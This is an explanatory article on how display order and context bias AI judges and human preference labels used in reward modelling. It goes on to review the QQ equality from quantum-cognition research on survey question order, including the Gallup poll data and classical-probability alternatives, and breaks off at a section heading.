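# Order and context effects in AI judges and human preference labels

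## What are order effects, and how do judgments become a reward?

An order effect is a change in an answer caused only by the order in which questions or options appear. Psychologists and pollsters first studied these effects in people, but they also occur when language models, the systems behind chatbots, grade text. Developers train language models partly on judgments of their outputs. Some of these judgments come from people and others from an AI judge, a language model that scores a response or chooses the better of two. If a judgment depends on which response the judge read first, that order can affect the trained model.

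*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that swapping the display order reversed between 24% and 53% of the verdicts of four AI judges that had to pick a winner.

### From a verdict to a reward

Developers usually use judgments to train a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) breaks this process into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preferences and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that gives each response a number. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses get higher numbers.

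The reward is built from preference labels, each of which records a judgment that one response to a prompt is better than another. Lambert estimates that a human label costs about a dollar or more and an AI label less than a cent. This difference explains much of the appeal of AI judges, though leading laboratories still treat their human labels as a competitive advantage.

A label records a choice, and training needs a number. The Bradley–Terry model supplies the link. It assumes that every response i has a reward r_i, and that the chance of i beating j depends on the two rewards alone:

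P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give σ(0) = 0.5. A lead of 2 gives about an 88% chance of winning, and a deficit of 2 gives about 12%. The reward gap therefore equals the log-odds of winning, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing. Predictions depend only on this gap, so adding five points to every reward doesn't change them.

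Suppose judges compare responses A and B 100 times and choose A 75 times. The odds are 75 to 25, or 3, and the reward gap is ln 3, about 1.10. If they choose A 90 times, the odds are 9 and the gap is about 2.20. Moving from 50% to 75% therefore increases the gap as much as moving from 75% to 90%, so a few percentage points of bias change the gap more when the comparison is lopsided than when it is close.

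Real datasets rarely hold a hundred verdicts on one pair, so developers train a reward model to predict rewards from the text, which lets it score responses that nobody has judged. The model is usually a language model with a small added layer that outputs a single number. For each label, the training procedure computes a loss of −log σ(r_c − r_r), where r_c is the reward of the chosen response and r_r is the reward of the rejected one. The loss is small when the chosen response scores much higher and large when it scores lower. In the example, 75 labels push the gap up and 25 push it down, and the total loss is lowest when σ(gap) = 0.75, which again gives a gap of 1.10.

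In the last step, the language model writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. A penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from a frozen copy of the original. Lambert notes that this loop often runs for thousands or millions of batches, so a small but consistent error in the reward can affect the model many times. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model but uses the same labels and the same Bradley–Terry formula.

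The formula has no term for display order, so if it predicts that A wins 75% of the time when shown first, it must predict 75% when A is shown second. When real verdicts differ between the two positions, fitting the formula either treats the difference as noise or absorbs it into the rewards.

### One response at a time, or two

Developers can collect judgments in two ways. In pointwise judging, the judge sees one response and gives it a score, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two responses and names the better one, or declares a tie if the instructions allow one. Lambert reports that developers commonly train on comparisons and keep scores as supplementary information.

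The two formats can be converted into each other, with some loss. UltraFeedback, an early and influential dataset of AI feedback, used an AI judge to score several responses to each prompt. The original dataset and its derivatives pair the highest-scoring response with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one. Human labellers often mark how strongly they prefer A or B on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers usually keep only which response was preferred.

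A pointwise judge scores each response without seeing a rival, so a response can't gain an advantage from being read before or after one. Order within the scoring instructions can still affect the score. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), several AI judges favoured scores on a five-point rubric according to their place in the list. One leaned towards the top of the list, two leaned towards the bottom, and another was nearly even.

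The two formats can also give different results for the same responses. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of responses fifty times each and score every response fifty times on a ten-point scale. The average scores within a pair differed by 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet the same judges regularly picked a winner when asked to choose. Yagubyan takes this to mean that forcing a choice makes weak or absent preferences look decisive. That may be right, but the pairs were closely matched by design and both responses averaged above nine out of ten, which left little room on the scale to separate them. A comparison might also pick up a real difference that is too small to show in a ten-point score.

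### Question order, response order and context

People use "order effect" loosely for several different things, and the mathematics that fits one of them need not fit another.

A question-order effect occurs when the order of two questions changes how people answer them. Suppose a restaurant asks diners whether the service was good and whether the meal was worth the price. A diner who has just complained about a slow waiter may answer the price question more harshly than one who heard it first. The same situation arises when a developer asks an AI judge, in one conversation, whether a response is accurate and whether it is helpful. In human opinion surveys, such pairs of answers follow a rule called the QQ equality, under which the chance of getting one "yes" and one "no" is the same whichever question comes first.

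Position bias involves one question and two options. For example, someone tastes two glasses of wine, says which is better, and tends to name whichever came first. Similarly, a pairwise AI judge shows position bias when it favours the response in the first or the second position regardless of content. The QQ equality does not apply directly because the judge gives a single answer, "the first" or "the second", so there is no pair of answers that could agree or disagree. Telling the judge to ignore position does not always remove the bias. Lambert reprints the judging prompt from MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, which tells the judge to avoid position bias and disregard the order of the responses. Yagubyan notes that the MT-Bench study found position bias anyway.

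A context effect, the broadest of these, is any change in a judgment that comes from wording, earlier judgments or other items in view while the judged item stays the same. A $60 jacket looks cheap on a rack of $200 jackets and expensive on a rack of $20 ones. A mediocre response may likewise look good to a labeller who has just read ten bad ones. A question-order effect is a context effect in which the other question is the context. It is worth naming separately because it comes with an exact rule, which most context effects lack.

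Researchers are concerned about context effects in human judgment as well as in AI judges. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, published in 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. The first is "biased and context-sensitive judgement", and the others are contested values, limited attention, limited counterfactual reasoning and limited expertise. They base their case on how often human judgment enters the process: people curate the training data, state preferences, audit finished systems and watch them at work. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) cite the paper in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* to support their claim that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement". They include methods that use AI feedback among those that human judgment informs.

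An overlapping group of researchers, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, describes more specific mechanisms in the workshop proposal *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*. These include irrelevant alternatives that shift preferences between options and anchoring, the pull of an initial number on later estimates. They argue that these distortions contaminate the feedback behind production AI systems. They also acknowledge that researchers have rarely applied the literature on these effects to judgments of open-ended text, so the claim relies on experiments with other kinds of choice. Lambert raises the related concern that reward modelling treats labels as independent of one another, although a person's preferences may shift over a long labelling session.

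### Random error and systematic shift

Some inconsistency averages out over many labels. If A's true winning rate is 75% and each verdict is an independent draw, a hundred labels will typically miss that rate by about four percentage points, and ten thousand labels by less than half a point. Taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts also reduces inconsistency on a single pair. In Yagubyan's experiment, 13.6% of repeated verdicts on average went against the judge's own majority, and a vote of eleven verdicts was enough to match the majority from fifty trials with 95% probability. Yagubyan shuffled the display order between trials, so part of that variation may be an order effect rather than chance. Voting recovers the response the judge usually chooses, which can still be the wrong one.

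A systematic shift behaves differently, because collecting more labels in the same order does not remove it. Suppose the same pair has true odds of 3 to 1 in favour of A, and appearing first doubles a response's odds. A then wins at 6 to 1 from the first position, or 86% of the time, and at 3 to 2 from the second, or 60%. If A always appears first, ten thousand labels will give a precise estimate of 86%, and the reward gap will be ln 6, about 1.79, instead of the correct ln 3, about 1.10.

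Lambert offers a rule of thumb: human labels are "high-noise and low-bias", and AI labels are "low-noise and high-bias". If so, systematic shifts deserve the most attention in AI labels, which are cheap enough to collect in large numbers and average away random error. The claim that human labels have low bias is harder to accept without qualification. AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda starts from the concern that limited attention, cognitive biases and idiosyncratic expectations put systematic error into the training signal.

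A systematic shift can be corrected when its form is known. In the example, the correction needs only one extra parameter, b, the fixed amount that position adds to the log-odds of the response shown first. The log-odds of A winning are then r_A − r_B + b when A comes first and r_A − r_B − b when it comes second. The two observed rates give log-odds of 1.79 and 0.41. Half their sum is 1.10, the true reward gap, and half their difference is b = 0.69, or ln 2, which matches the doubling of the odds built into the example.

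Researchers already build models on this principle. *BayesJudge* (2026) fits a single position-bias number for each AI judge from pairs shown in both orders, and the fitted numbers differ widely between judges. *DIAL* (2026) estimates the order effect in one stage and the match with human preferences in another, which separates a judge's position bias from its other preferences. If the effect of position varies across pairs in a way that a constant b does not capture, a correction based on a single number will be too large for some pairs and too small for others.

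Order effects are easier to isolate than other biases because an experimenter can swap two responses without changing either one. Length can't be tested this way. A judge that prefers long answers will choose the longer one in either position, and we can't tell from the labels alone whether it was also better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues formally that quality and a judge's taste in presentation are perfectly confounded in comparison data, so any correction requires an outside assumption or further evidence. Among the fifteen AI judges in that study, the preference for length was strong in cheap models and absent in frontier ones, so a correction suited to one judge could introduce errors into another's labels.

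## What is the QQ equality, and how well does it hold in human surveys?

In September 1997, the polling company Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether President Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and whether Vice President Al Gore was. Half heard the Clinton question first, and half heard the Gore question first. 50% of respondents called Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57% did when asked about him second. For Gore, the share fell from 68% when he came first to 60% when he came second. Gore therefore led Clinton by 18 points in answers to the first question, but by only 3 points in answers to the second.

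The joint answers have a regularity that can't be seen in these headline rates. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) tabulates those answers for the people who said a plain "yes" or "no", 447 in one order and 432 in the other. Each half of the table below adds up to one.

| | Clinton first: Gore "yes" | Clinton first: Gore "no" | Gore first: Gore "yes" | Gore first: Gore "no" |
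|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton "yes" | .4899 | .0447 | .5625 | .0255 |
| Clinton "no" | .1767 | .2886 | .1991 | .2130 |

Among these respondents, when each question is asked second instead of first, the "yes" rate for Clinton rises from 53.5% to 58.8% and the rate for Gore falls from 76.2% to 66.7%. Such changes in a question's overall "yes" rate are called marginal order effects, and these are large for a poll.

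When the Clinton question came first, the share of people who gave different answers about the two men was .0447 + .1767 = .2214, or 99 out of 447. When the Gore question came first, it was .1991 + .0255 = .2246, or 97 out of 432. This sum changed by only a third of a percentage point, although each of the four cells changed by roughly two to eight points.

### What the equality allows

Take any two yes/no questions, A and B. Write p(AyBn) for the chance that a person who hears A first says "yes" to A and then "no" to B, and p(BnAy) for the chance of the same two answers from a person who hears B first. The QQ equality, short for "quantum question", is

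p(AyBn) + p(AnBy) = p(ByAn) + p(BnAy).

Under the QQ equality, the chance of giving different answers to two questions is the same in both orders. The chance in one order minus the chance in the other is q, so q is zero when the equality holds. In the Clinton–Gore poll, q is −.0031.

The four shares in each order add up to one, so the equality holds for differing answers exactly when it holds for matching ones. Vanderbilt University's *The Quantum Question Equality* uses the matching version on the grounds that it shows the symmetry better: p(AyBy) + p(AnBn) = p(ByAy) + p(BnAn).

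The rule allows many kinds of order effects. Suppose that changing the order from AB to BA raises the yes–yes share by e. The no–no share must then fall by e. If the share saying "yes" to A and "no" to B falls by d, the share saying "no" to A and "yes" to B must rise by d. The "yes" rate for A therefore changes by e − d and the rate for B by e + d. Since e and d can be positive or negative, the two rates can rise together, fall together or move in opposite directions. A pollster who publishes only the "yes" rate for each question therefore leaves out the joint shares needed to test the equality.

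Two questions with no order effect satisfy the equality trivially, so only pairs that show an effect test it well. Each respondent also hears only one order, so the comparison is between groups and can't show how a given person would have answered in the other order.

### Belief as an arrow

Wang and Busemeyer derived the equality from quantum probability, the mathematics that physicists developed for measurements whose results depend on their order. They use only the mathematics, and Busemeyer and Wang (2015) state in *Quantum Cognition* that the research is not concerned with whether the brain is a quantum computer.

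In the simplest version, two axes at right angles represent the answers "yes, Clinton is honest" and "no, he isn't". The right angle means that the answers exclude each other. A person's belief is an arrow of length 1 that starts where the axes cross. A perpendicular dropped from the arrow's tip to the "yes" axis marks off a length along that axis, and the square of that length is the chance of a "yes". The chance of a "no" is found the same way on the other axis, and the two chances always add up to one, by Pythagoras's theorem. In Wang and Busemeyer's illustration, the lengths are .8367 and .5477, which gives a 70% chance of "yes" and a 30% chance of "no".

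The Gore question has its own pair of axes, rotated 45 degrees from Clinton's in the illustration. The same arrow lies close to the "yes, Gore is honest" axis, and its projection onto that axis has length .9789. The chance of a "yes" when the Gore question comes first is the square of that length, or 96%.

Answering a question moves the arrow. After a "yes" to Clinton, it lies along the Clinton "yes" axis, rescaled to length 1, and the Gore question starts from there. The Clinton and Gore axes are 45 degrees apart, so every answer to the second question has a 50% chance. Gore's rate therefore drops from 96% to 50% when his question comes second, and Clinton's drops from 70% to 50%. The 26-point gap between them disappears, which exaggerates what Gallup saw. Wang and Busemeyer chose the angles to produce that pattern and did not fit them to the poll.

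The disagreement rate is the same in both orders. With Clinton first, the chance of "yes" to Clinton and "no" to Gore is .70 × .50 = .35, and the chance of the reverse is .30 × .50 = .15. With Gore first, the chance of "yes" to Gore and "no" to Clinton is .96 × .50 = .48, and the chance of the reverse is .04 × .50 = .02. Each pair adds up to .50.

If the two questions share the same axes, the first answer does not disturb the second, so there is no order effect. Wang and Busemeyer expect this when people have long experience of considering the two questions together. They expect order effects when the pair is unusual and people must form an answer on the spot.

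A two-dimensional model is too simple for real polls. It requires the chance of a Gore "yes" after a Clinton "yes" to equal the chance of a Clinton "yes" after a Gore "yes", because both depend only on the angle between the two axes. In the Gallup data, the first is 92% and the second is 74%. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci, 2015) turned this symmetry into a set of tests called the Grand Reciprocity equations. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi, 2015) reports that most existing data sets fail them.

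The general model avoids the problem by using a space with more dimensions. In that space, "yes" can be a plane or something larger, and the chance of one "yes" after another need not be symmetric. Extra dimensions also let the model fit a wider range of poll results, which would be a serious weakness if they removed every firm prediction. The QQ equality is the prediction that remains however many dimensions the model has.

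### The proof

Let S be the belief arrow. Let A be the operation that projects an arrow onto the "yes" answer to question A, and let B do the same for question B. If I is the operation that leaves an arrow unchanged, then I − A projects onto the "no" answer to question A. Projecting a second time onto the same answer changes nothing, so AA = A.

The chance of "yes" to A followed by "no" to B is the squared length of (I − B)AS. In the usual notation for inner products, that squared length equals ⟨S, A(I − B)A S⟩. The chance of "no" followed by "yes" is likewise ⟨S, (I − A)B(I − A) S⟩. Adding the two operators gives

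A(I − B)A + (I − A)B(I − A)
= A − ABA + B − AB − BA + ABA
= A + B − AB − BA.

The two ABA terms, which depend on the order of the questions, cancel. The last line stays the same when A and B are swapped, so the chance of disagreement is the same in both orders.

The last line also equals (A − B)². The chance of disagreement is therefore the squared distance between the tips of the shadows that S casts on "yes to A" and "yes to B". That distance is the same whichever question is asked first.

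The algebra doesn't depend on the number of dimensions or on people resembling one another. The equality holds for each respondent separately, even if each has a different arrow and different axes, so it also holds for their average. A survey needs only random assignment, which gives both halves the same mixture of people. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) likewise notes that the equality holds automatically in every quantum model built from projections.

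The proof requires exactly two questions with two answers each, so it doesn't cover surveys that offer "unsure" as a third answer or use a five-point scale. According to the Vanderbilt page, an extension to more questions or more answers is very unlikely.

### The first six data sets

Wang and Busemeyer began with four Gallup polls from a 2002 review by Moore, who had sorted question-order effects into four patterns. In two of them, the gap between the two "yes" rates shrinks, as with Clinton and Gore, or grows. In the other two, both rates rise or both fall when their question comes second. Wang and Busemeyer also included two laboratory experiments of their own. In the table, z is q divided by its standard error, and a z above 1.96 or below -1.96 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

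| Questions A and B | "Yes" to A, asked first → second | "Yes" to B, asked first → second | Differing answers, AB | Differing answers, BA | q | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton, Gore honest (Gallup, 1997) | 53.5% → 58.8% | 76.2% → 66.7% | 22.1% | 22.5% | −.003 | −0.11 |
| Gingrich, Dole honest (Gallup, 1995) | 47.6% → 40.8% | 68.7% → 71.4% | 40.3% | 40.6% | −.003 | −0.09 |
| Whites dislike blacks, blacks dislike whites (Gallup, 1996) | 41.6% → 53.9% | 46.1% → 56.0% | 17.9% | 19.8% | −.019 | −0.74 |
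| Rose, Jackson in Hall of Fame (Gallup, 1999) | 66.2% → 53.9% | 48.3% → 35.6% | 34.2% | 19.0% | .151 | 5.30 |
| Racial hostility, repeated (laboratory) | 31.0% → 53.7% | 38.9% → 54.3% | 35.3% | 27.8% | .076 | 1.22 |
| Affirmative action for minorities, for women (laboratory) | 52.5% → 59.4% | 69.8% → 64.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% | .043 | 0.83 |

The 1996 poll on racial hostility is good evidence for the equality. The "yes" rates for the two questions rose by 12.3 and 9.9 points when each was asked second, while the share of respondents who answered the two questions differently changed by less than two points.

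Some of the other matches are less precise than they look. The standard error of q in the Clinton–Gore poll is about .028, so the data are compatible with a true q from about −.06 to .05, and the closeness of the observed −.003 to zero is partly luck. The laboratory experiments had little more than a hundred people in each order. Wang and Busemeyer describe the affirmative-action result as highly accurate, but its q of .043 has a standard error of .052, so the data are also compatible with a true value as high as .14.

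Excluding the baseball poll, the squares of the five z values add up to 2.7, whereas chance alone would produce about 5 on average if the equality held exactly. Together, the five data sets show no evidence of a violation, though a violation of a few percentage points could easily go undetected.

The equality is also the only part of the model that these data test strictly. Wang and Busemeyer estimate how similar the two "yes" answers are on an index from −1 to 1, and in the model this similarity determines which way the rates move. The index is .84 for the "yes" answers about Clinton and Gore. They estimate it from the same answers whose movement it is meant to explain, whereas the prediction q = 0 follows from the algebra, with no parameters to fit.

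### The baseball poll

In July 1999 Gallup asked whether Pete Rose and "Shoeless" Joe Jackson, two banned baseball players, should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. Respondents were far more likely to give the two men different verdicts when asked about Rose first, a difference too large to attribute to chance (z = 5.3). Most of the change came from respondents who would admit Rose but not Jackson, whose share was 32.4% with Rose first and 12.3% with Jackson first.

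Many respondents knew too little about the players to judge them, so before asking about each one, interviewers explained why he was ineligible. Rose was ineligible because of charges that he had gambled on games, and Jackson because of charges that he had taken gamblers' money to fix the 1919 World Series.

Wang and Busemeyer's proof requires that answering the first question be the only thing that changes the context of the second, and they say the baseball poll broke this condition. The algebra supports their explanation. It uses the same starting arrow S for both orders and applies the second projection directly to the result of the first. In the poll, one group first heard a story about betting and the other a story about a fixed championship, so the starting arrows differed. Each group then heard another story before its second question, which moved the arrow again. As a result, the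 order-dependent terms no longer have to cancel.

The condition excludes many real surveys. In *Modelling Attitudes to Climate Change*, Kitto, Sonnenburg and colleagues found signs of an order effect when 533 Australians answered questions about climate, politics and science, but they could not readily apply the test because it requires consecutive questions with no other question or information in between. They add that surveys usually consist of scales with several questions and several possible responses.

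Readers have reason to be wary of an exemption for the one data set that failed. Wang and Busemeyer write that their model is "predicted" to fail on the baseball poll, but Moore had reviewed that poll in 2002, eleven years before their paper. A reader can't tell whether they identified the condition before or after they saw the result. The baseball poll is also the only one of the six in which both "yes" rates fell, so the background stories might not be what sets it apart. Wang and Busemeyer answer that their model can produce a double fall, and it does when they force the equality on these data, but the falls are about 8 points each, while the observed ones are 12 and 13.

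Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi give another argument against the exemption. They point out that a survey could include the background in the question itself and ask, "As you may know, Rose is ineligible because of gambling charges; do you think he should be eligible?" Respondents would hear exactly the same words in the same order, but formally no information would come between the questions, so the equality should apply.

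Defenders of the model can reply that even when the question is reworded, the listener still learns something before answering. Learning followed by answering is not a projection, and the proof covers only projections. This reply is consistent, but it is hard to apply in practice because almost any question carries some information. A question about Clinton's honesty, for example, may remind a respondent of a scandal. Unless someone can say in advance which questions inform people, a defender of the equality could blame any failure on hidden information.

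In Innovations Report's *Quantum theory reveals puzzling pattern in how people respond to some surveys*, Wang says that the researchers derived the equality "before we looked at any data". Wang and Busemeyer also acknowledge that Niestegge had independently derived the same property in 2008, in a paper on the axioms of quantum theory that had nothing to do with polls. The equality was therefore not made to fit Gallup's numbers. There is no similar evidence that the exemption was proposed before the data were seen, so it needed to be tested on new data collected under the stated condition.

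### Seventy surveys

A year later, Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) tested the equality in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, using 70 national surveys of 651 to 3,006 people each and two laboratory experiments. They reported strong support. The surveys came from Gallup and the Pew Research Center and asked two questions back to back. The baseball poll was not among them. Innovations Report dates the surveys to 2001–2011 but also includes the 1997 Clinton–Gore poll, so the new evidence overlaps slightly with the old.

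Busemeyer and Wang plot each of the 70 results as a point. The horizontal axis shows the change in the share answering "yes" to A and "no" to B when the order changes, and the vertical axis shows the change in the share giving the opposite answers. If the equality holds, the two changes cancel and every point lies on a line through the origin with a slope of −1. The points cluster around that line, and the correlation between the two changes is −.82.

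Sampling error accounts for some of that correlation, because in any sample a few extra people in one cell leave fewer for the others. If each of the two cells held 20% of respondents and there were no order effects, chance alone would produce a correlation of about −.25. The observed −.82 is much stronger, but a correlation only measures how closely the points follow some line. The stricter evidence is that they follow the line the equality predicts.

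With 1,000 people split evenly between the two question orders and a disagreement rate of 30%, the standard error of q is about .03, so a single survey of this kind would usually miss a true q of three percentage points. Averaging q over many surveys would not help, because its sign depends on which question is labeled A, and positive and negative values would cancel. The spread of q across surveys is more informative. If the equality is exact, that spread should be no wider than sampling error.

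Innovations Report states that the researchers found the pattern in every survey, and quotes Wang as saying that the difference is "always nearly zero". Both statements are plausible if they mean that the difference was small in every survey. But we shouldn't expect all 70 surveys to pass a 5% significance test, because about three or four would fail by chance even if the equality were exactly true.

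This is strong evidence that q stays small when one question directly follows another. It is weaker evidence that background stories caused the baseball failure, since successes without such stories don't show that the stories cause failures. Researchers could test this explanation cheaply by telling every respondent both baseball stories at the start and then asking the two questions in random order. Respondents would all begin with the same information, and only the first answer would come between the questions, so the model would predict a q of zero. If the disagreement rates still differed by fifteen points, the explanation would be wrong.

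### Later tests

Reviewers in the field now treat the equality as well established. *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision* (2025) states that question-order effects generally satisfy it, and *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* extends the claim from attitudes to perception and memory. Two later experiments show that the equality is hard to check with small samples or when testing several hypotheses at once.

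For a master's thesis at the University of Rijeka, *Kvantno probabilističko modeliranje u kognitivnoj psihologiji*, Švogor (2018) asked 521 people three questions about a watercolour: whether they liked it, whether they would hang it on their wall, and whether they thought it was expensive. Švogor had the picture painted for the study so that nobody would already have an opinion of it. Between 83 and 91 people answered in each of the six possible orders, which allowed six comparisons between neighbouring questions. The absolute values of q ranged from .014 to .141, and none was statistically significant.

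Švogor counts this as agreement with the equality, but the groups were so small that q had to reach about 11 to 14 percentage points to be statistically significant. The largest z was 1.94, just short of the threshold. The squares of the six z values add up to 11.5, compared with an average of 6 expected by chance. That sum is only a rough guide because the comparisons share respondents, but it suggests a violation more than clear agreement.

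The thesis also reports a failure that its own numbers do not support. Švogor tested whether asking a third question beforehand changes q, and obtained z values of −29 and −26. One of these is for the difference between a q of .141 and a q of .107. With about 90 people in each group, the standard error of that difference is roughly .10, so z should be about 0.3. The same calculation gives a z of about 1.5 for the other comparison, so neither difference is significant.

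Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2016), in *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy*, tested the equality on a puzzle about a woman called Linda. After reading that she is outspoken and cares about social justice, most people judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Some quantum models explain this mistake by supposing that people mentally answer two questions in turn, whether Linda is a feminist and whether she is a bank teller. The experimenters asked people both questions explicitly, in both orders, using several characters besides Linda, with and without payment.

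They checked three predictions: the reciprocity equations of the simplest models, the existence of an order effect, and the QQ equality. They conclude that the results contradict the quantum explanation of the puzzle. Results could do this without violating the QQ equality, because the explanation also requires an order effect. If there were no order effect at all, the explanation would be refuted even though q would be exactly zero.

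## Does the QQ equality need a quantum explanation?

The QQ equality does not need a quantum explanation. Several models that use only ordinary probability also produce it, and one of them fits the Clinton–Gore poll closely. The quantum model's advantage is that it necessarily predicts q = 0, whereas many competing models can produce almost any value.

A poll that uses both question orders has six free numbers, three in each order. In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Kang (2026) points out that probability theory alone does not force q to be zero, because a different group of respondents answers in each order. Kang also credits Wang and Busemeyer with showing that standard Bayesian and Markov models do not generally satisfy the equality.

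In a Bayesian model, people revise their beliefs when they receive information. Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgement and decision* that stating an opinion gives the speaker no new information, so the belief can stay the same, leaving no order effect to explain. In a Markov model, the first answer can move a person into a different mental state, with some probability for each possible move. These moves can produce order effects, but q is zero only for special choices of the probabilities.

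The projection model leaves no such choice. Wang and colleagues therefore took the small values of q in their 72 data sets as strong evidence that human judgment is quantum in nature. They also challenged critics to find an ordinary model that does as well.

### People who repeat themselves

One possible explanation is that people tend to repeat their previous answer. Suppose a person answers question A and then hears question B. With probability r, the person gives the same answer again. Otherwise, the person answers B as if it had come first. Let u be the "yes" rate for A when A comes first, and v the "yes" rate for B when B comes first.

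The chance of "yes" to A and then "no" to B is u × (1 − r)(1 − v), since the person must say "yes", not repeat it, and then say "no". In the other order, the chance of "no" to B and then "yes" to A is (1 − v) × (1 − r)u, which is the same product. The same argument applies to "no" on A and "yes" on B. The chance of disagreement is therefore

(1 − r)[u(1 − v) + (1 − u)v]

in both orders, and q is zero for every value of u, v and r.

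The model still produces order effects. When B comes second, its "yes" rate is ru + (1 − r)v, a change of r(u − v). When A comes second, its rate changes by r(v − u), so repetition shifts the two rates by equal amounts in opposite directions.

In the Clinton–Gore poll, u is .535 for Clinton and v is .762 for Gore. If nobody repeated an answer, the model predicts that 48.2% of respondents would give different answers about the two men. About 22.3% did, so 1 − r is .223/.482, or .46, and r is about .54. The model then predicts that Clinton rises 12 points and Gore falls 12 when asked about second. Clinton actually rose 5.3 points and Gore fell 9.5. This misfit is too large to blame on chance. Even with the best-fitting values of u, v and r, the chi-squared statistic is about 15, and anything above 7.8 is significant at the 5% level.

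Much of that misfit comes from treating all respondents as identical. In this version, repeating an answer is the only reason someone who distrusts Gore would also distrust Clinton. Real respondents already had political loyalties, so many would have given matching answers even without repetition.

Suppose instead that everyone has a settled opinion: 47% trust both men, 20% trust neither, 28% trust only Gore and 5% trust only Clinton. Everyone answers the first question sincerely. On the second question, each person repeats the first answer with probability one-third and otherwise answers sincerely. Only people who trust just one of the men can give different answers to the two questions, and two-thirds of them do so in either order, so the equality holds exactly.

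| Answers | Observed | Identical respondents, r = .54 | Settled opinions, r = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton first: both "yes" | 49.0% | 47.6% | 48.7% |
| Clinton first: only Clinton "yes" | 4.5% | 5.9% | 3.3% |
| Clinton first: only Gore "yes" | 17.7% | 16.4% | 18.7% |
| Clinton first: both "no" | 28.9% | 30.1% | 29.3% |
| Gore first: both "yes" | 56.3% | 59.8% | 56.3% |
| Gore first: only Clinton "yes" | 2.6% | 5.9% | 3.3% |
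| Gore first: only Gore "yes" | 19.9% | 16.4% | 18.7% |
| Gore first: both "no" | 21.3% | 17.9% | 21.7% |

The settled-opinion version fits every cell to within 1.3 points. Its chi-squared statistic is about 3, well below the 6.0 needed for significance. It uses four adjustable parameters to fit six free numbers, so a good fit is not very surprising. But it shows that a poll can have large order effects and a q near zero without quantum mathematics.

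But repetition can't explain every poll. In the 1996 poll on racial hostility, each "yes" rate rose by about ten points or more when its question came second, whereas repetition must move the two rates in opposite directions. In the Gingrich–Dole poll, the gap between the two men grew from 21 points to 31. If r is the same for everyone, repetition can only shrink the gap, even if it reverses which rate is higher.

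Wang and colleagues had already considered a repetition model and rejected it. According to Kang, they noted that the model's order effects should be proportional to the difference between the two questions' "yes" rates, but in the human data the correlation was only .04.

Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder replied in *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* with a wider class of repeat-choice models. Some of these models guarantee the equality, and others make it very likely before any fitting. Kellen and colleagues report that the class accounts for the full set of surveys about as well as the quantum model does. They also object that Wang and colleagues pooled the answers as if all respondents were alike. For some ordinary models, this assumption causes too many false rejections to ignore. The table shows an example of this problem, in which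 the pooled version of a model fails badly but the version with differing respondents does not.

### Noise and priming

*Mathematical invariants in people's probabilistic reasoning* (Costello and Watts, 2017) offers a different account based on ordinary probability. In this account, people judge how likely something is by drawing examples from memory and counting how many fit, but they miscount each one with probability d. If the true proportion is P, the expected estimate is (1 − 2d)P + d, which is closer to one half than P is.

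To produce order effects, they add priming. Examples that a person counted as fitting question B stay active in memory and are more likely to turn up again when the person considers question A. In their formula, the "yes" rate for A therefore changes by

s(1 − 2d)²[P(A and B) − P(A)P(B)],

where s measures the strength of priming. The term in square brackets is positive when A and B tend to go together. Costello and Watts then show that changing the question order moves the yes–yes share and the no–no share by equal and opposite amounts, which is the QQ equality.

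Their derivation has a gap. They calculate the "yes" and "no" rates for the second question separately, and the two add up to more than one whenever A and B are positively associated. The calculation is valid only if the "yes" rate applies to people who answered "yes" to the first question and the "no" rate to people who answered "no". With that correction, the chance of disagreement is again the same in both orders.

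The model also has trouble with the Clinton–Gore poll that Costello and Watts use as their example, in which Clinton's rate rose and Gore's fell. The term in square brackets does not change when A and B swap places, so the formula as printed moves both rates by the same amount in the same direction. The repaired version also moves them in the same direction if respondents are alike, because both men's first-position rates are above one half.

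Their stronger evidence comes from experiments in which people estimate probabilities as numbers. Under probability theory, someone's estimates for A and for B should have the same sum as their estimates for "A and B" and for "A or B". The first sum was only .01 higher on average. The estimates for "A and B" and for "A and not B" should likewise add up to the estimate for A, but they exceeded it by .26 on average. The noise model explains both results because it adds an extra d to every estimate. The first comparison has two estimates on each side, so the d's cancel. The second has two on one side and one on the other, which leaves an extra d.

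Costello and Watts argue that the quantum model can't match this pattern. For any fixed order of A and B, the model requires either the second sum or its mirror image (the same sum with A and B exchanged) to be exactly zero, but both were about .25. This counts against the quantum model as a general theory of probability judgment. It is less relevant to polls, where people answer "yes" or "no" and don't estimate probabilities.

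### The simplest quantum models

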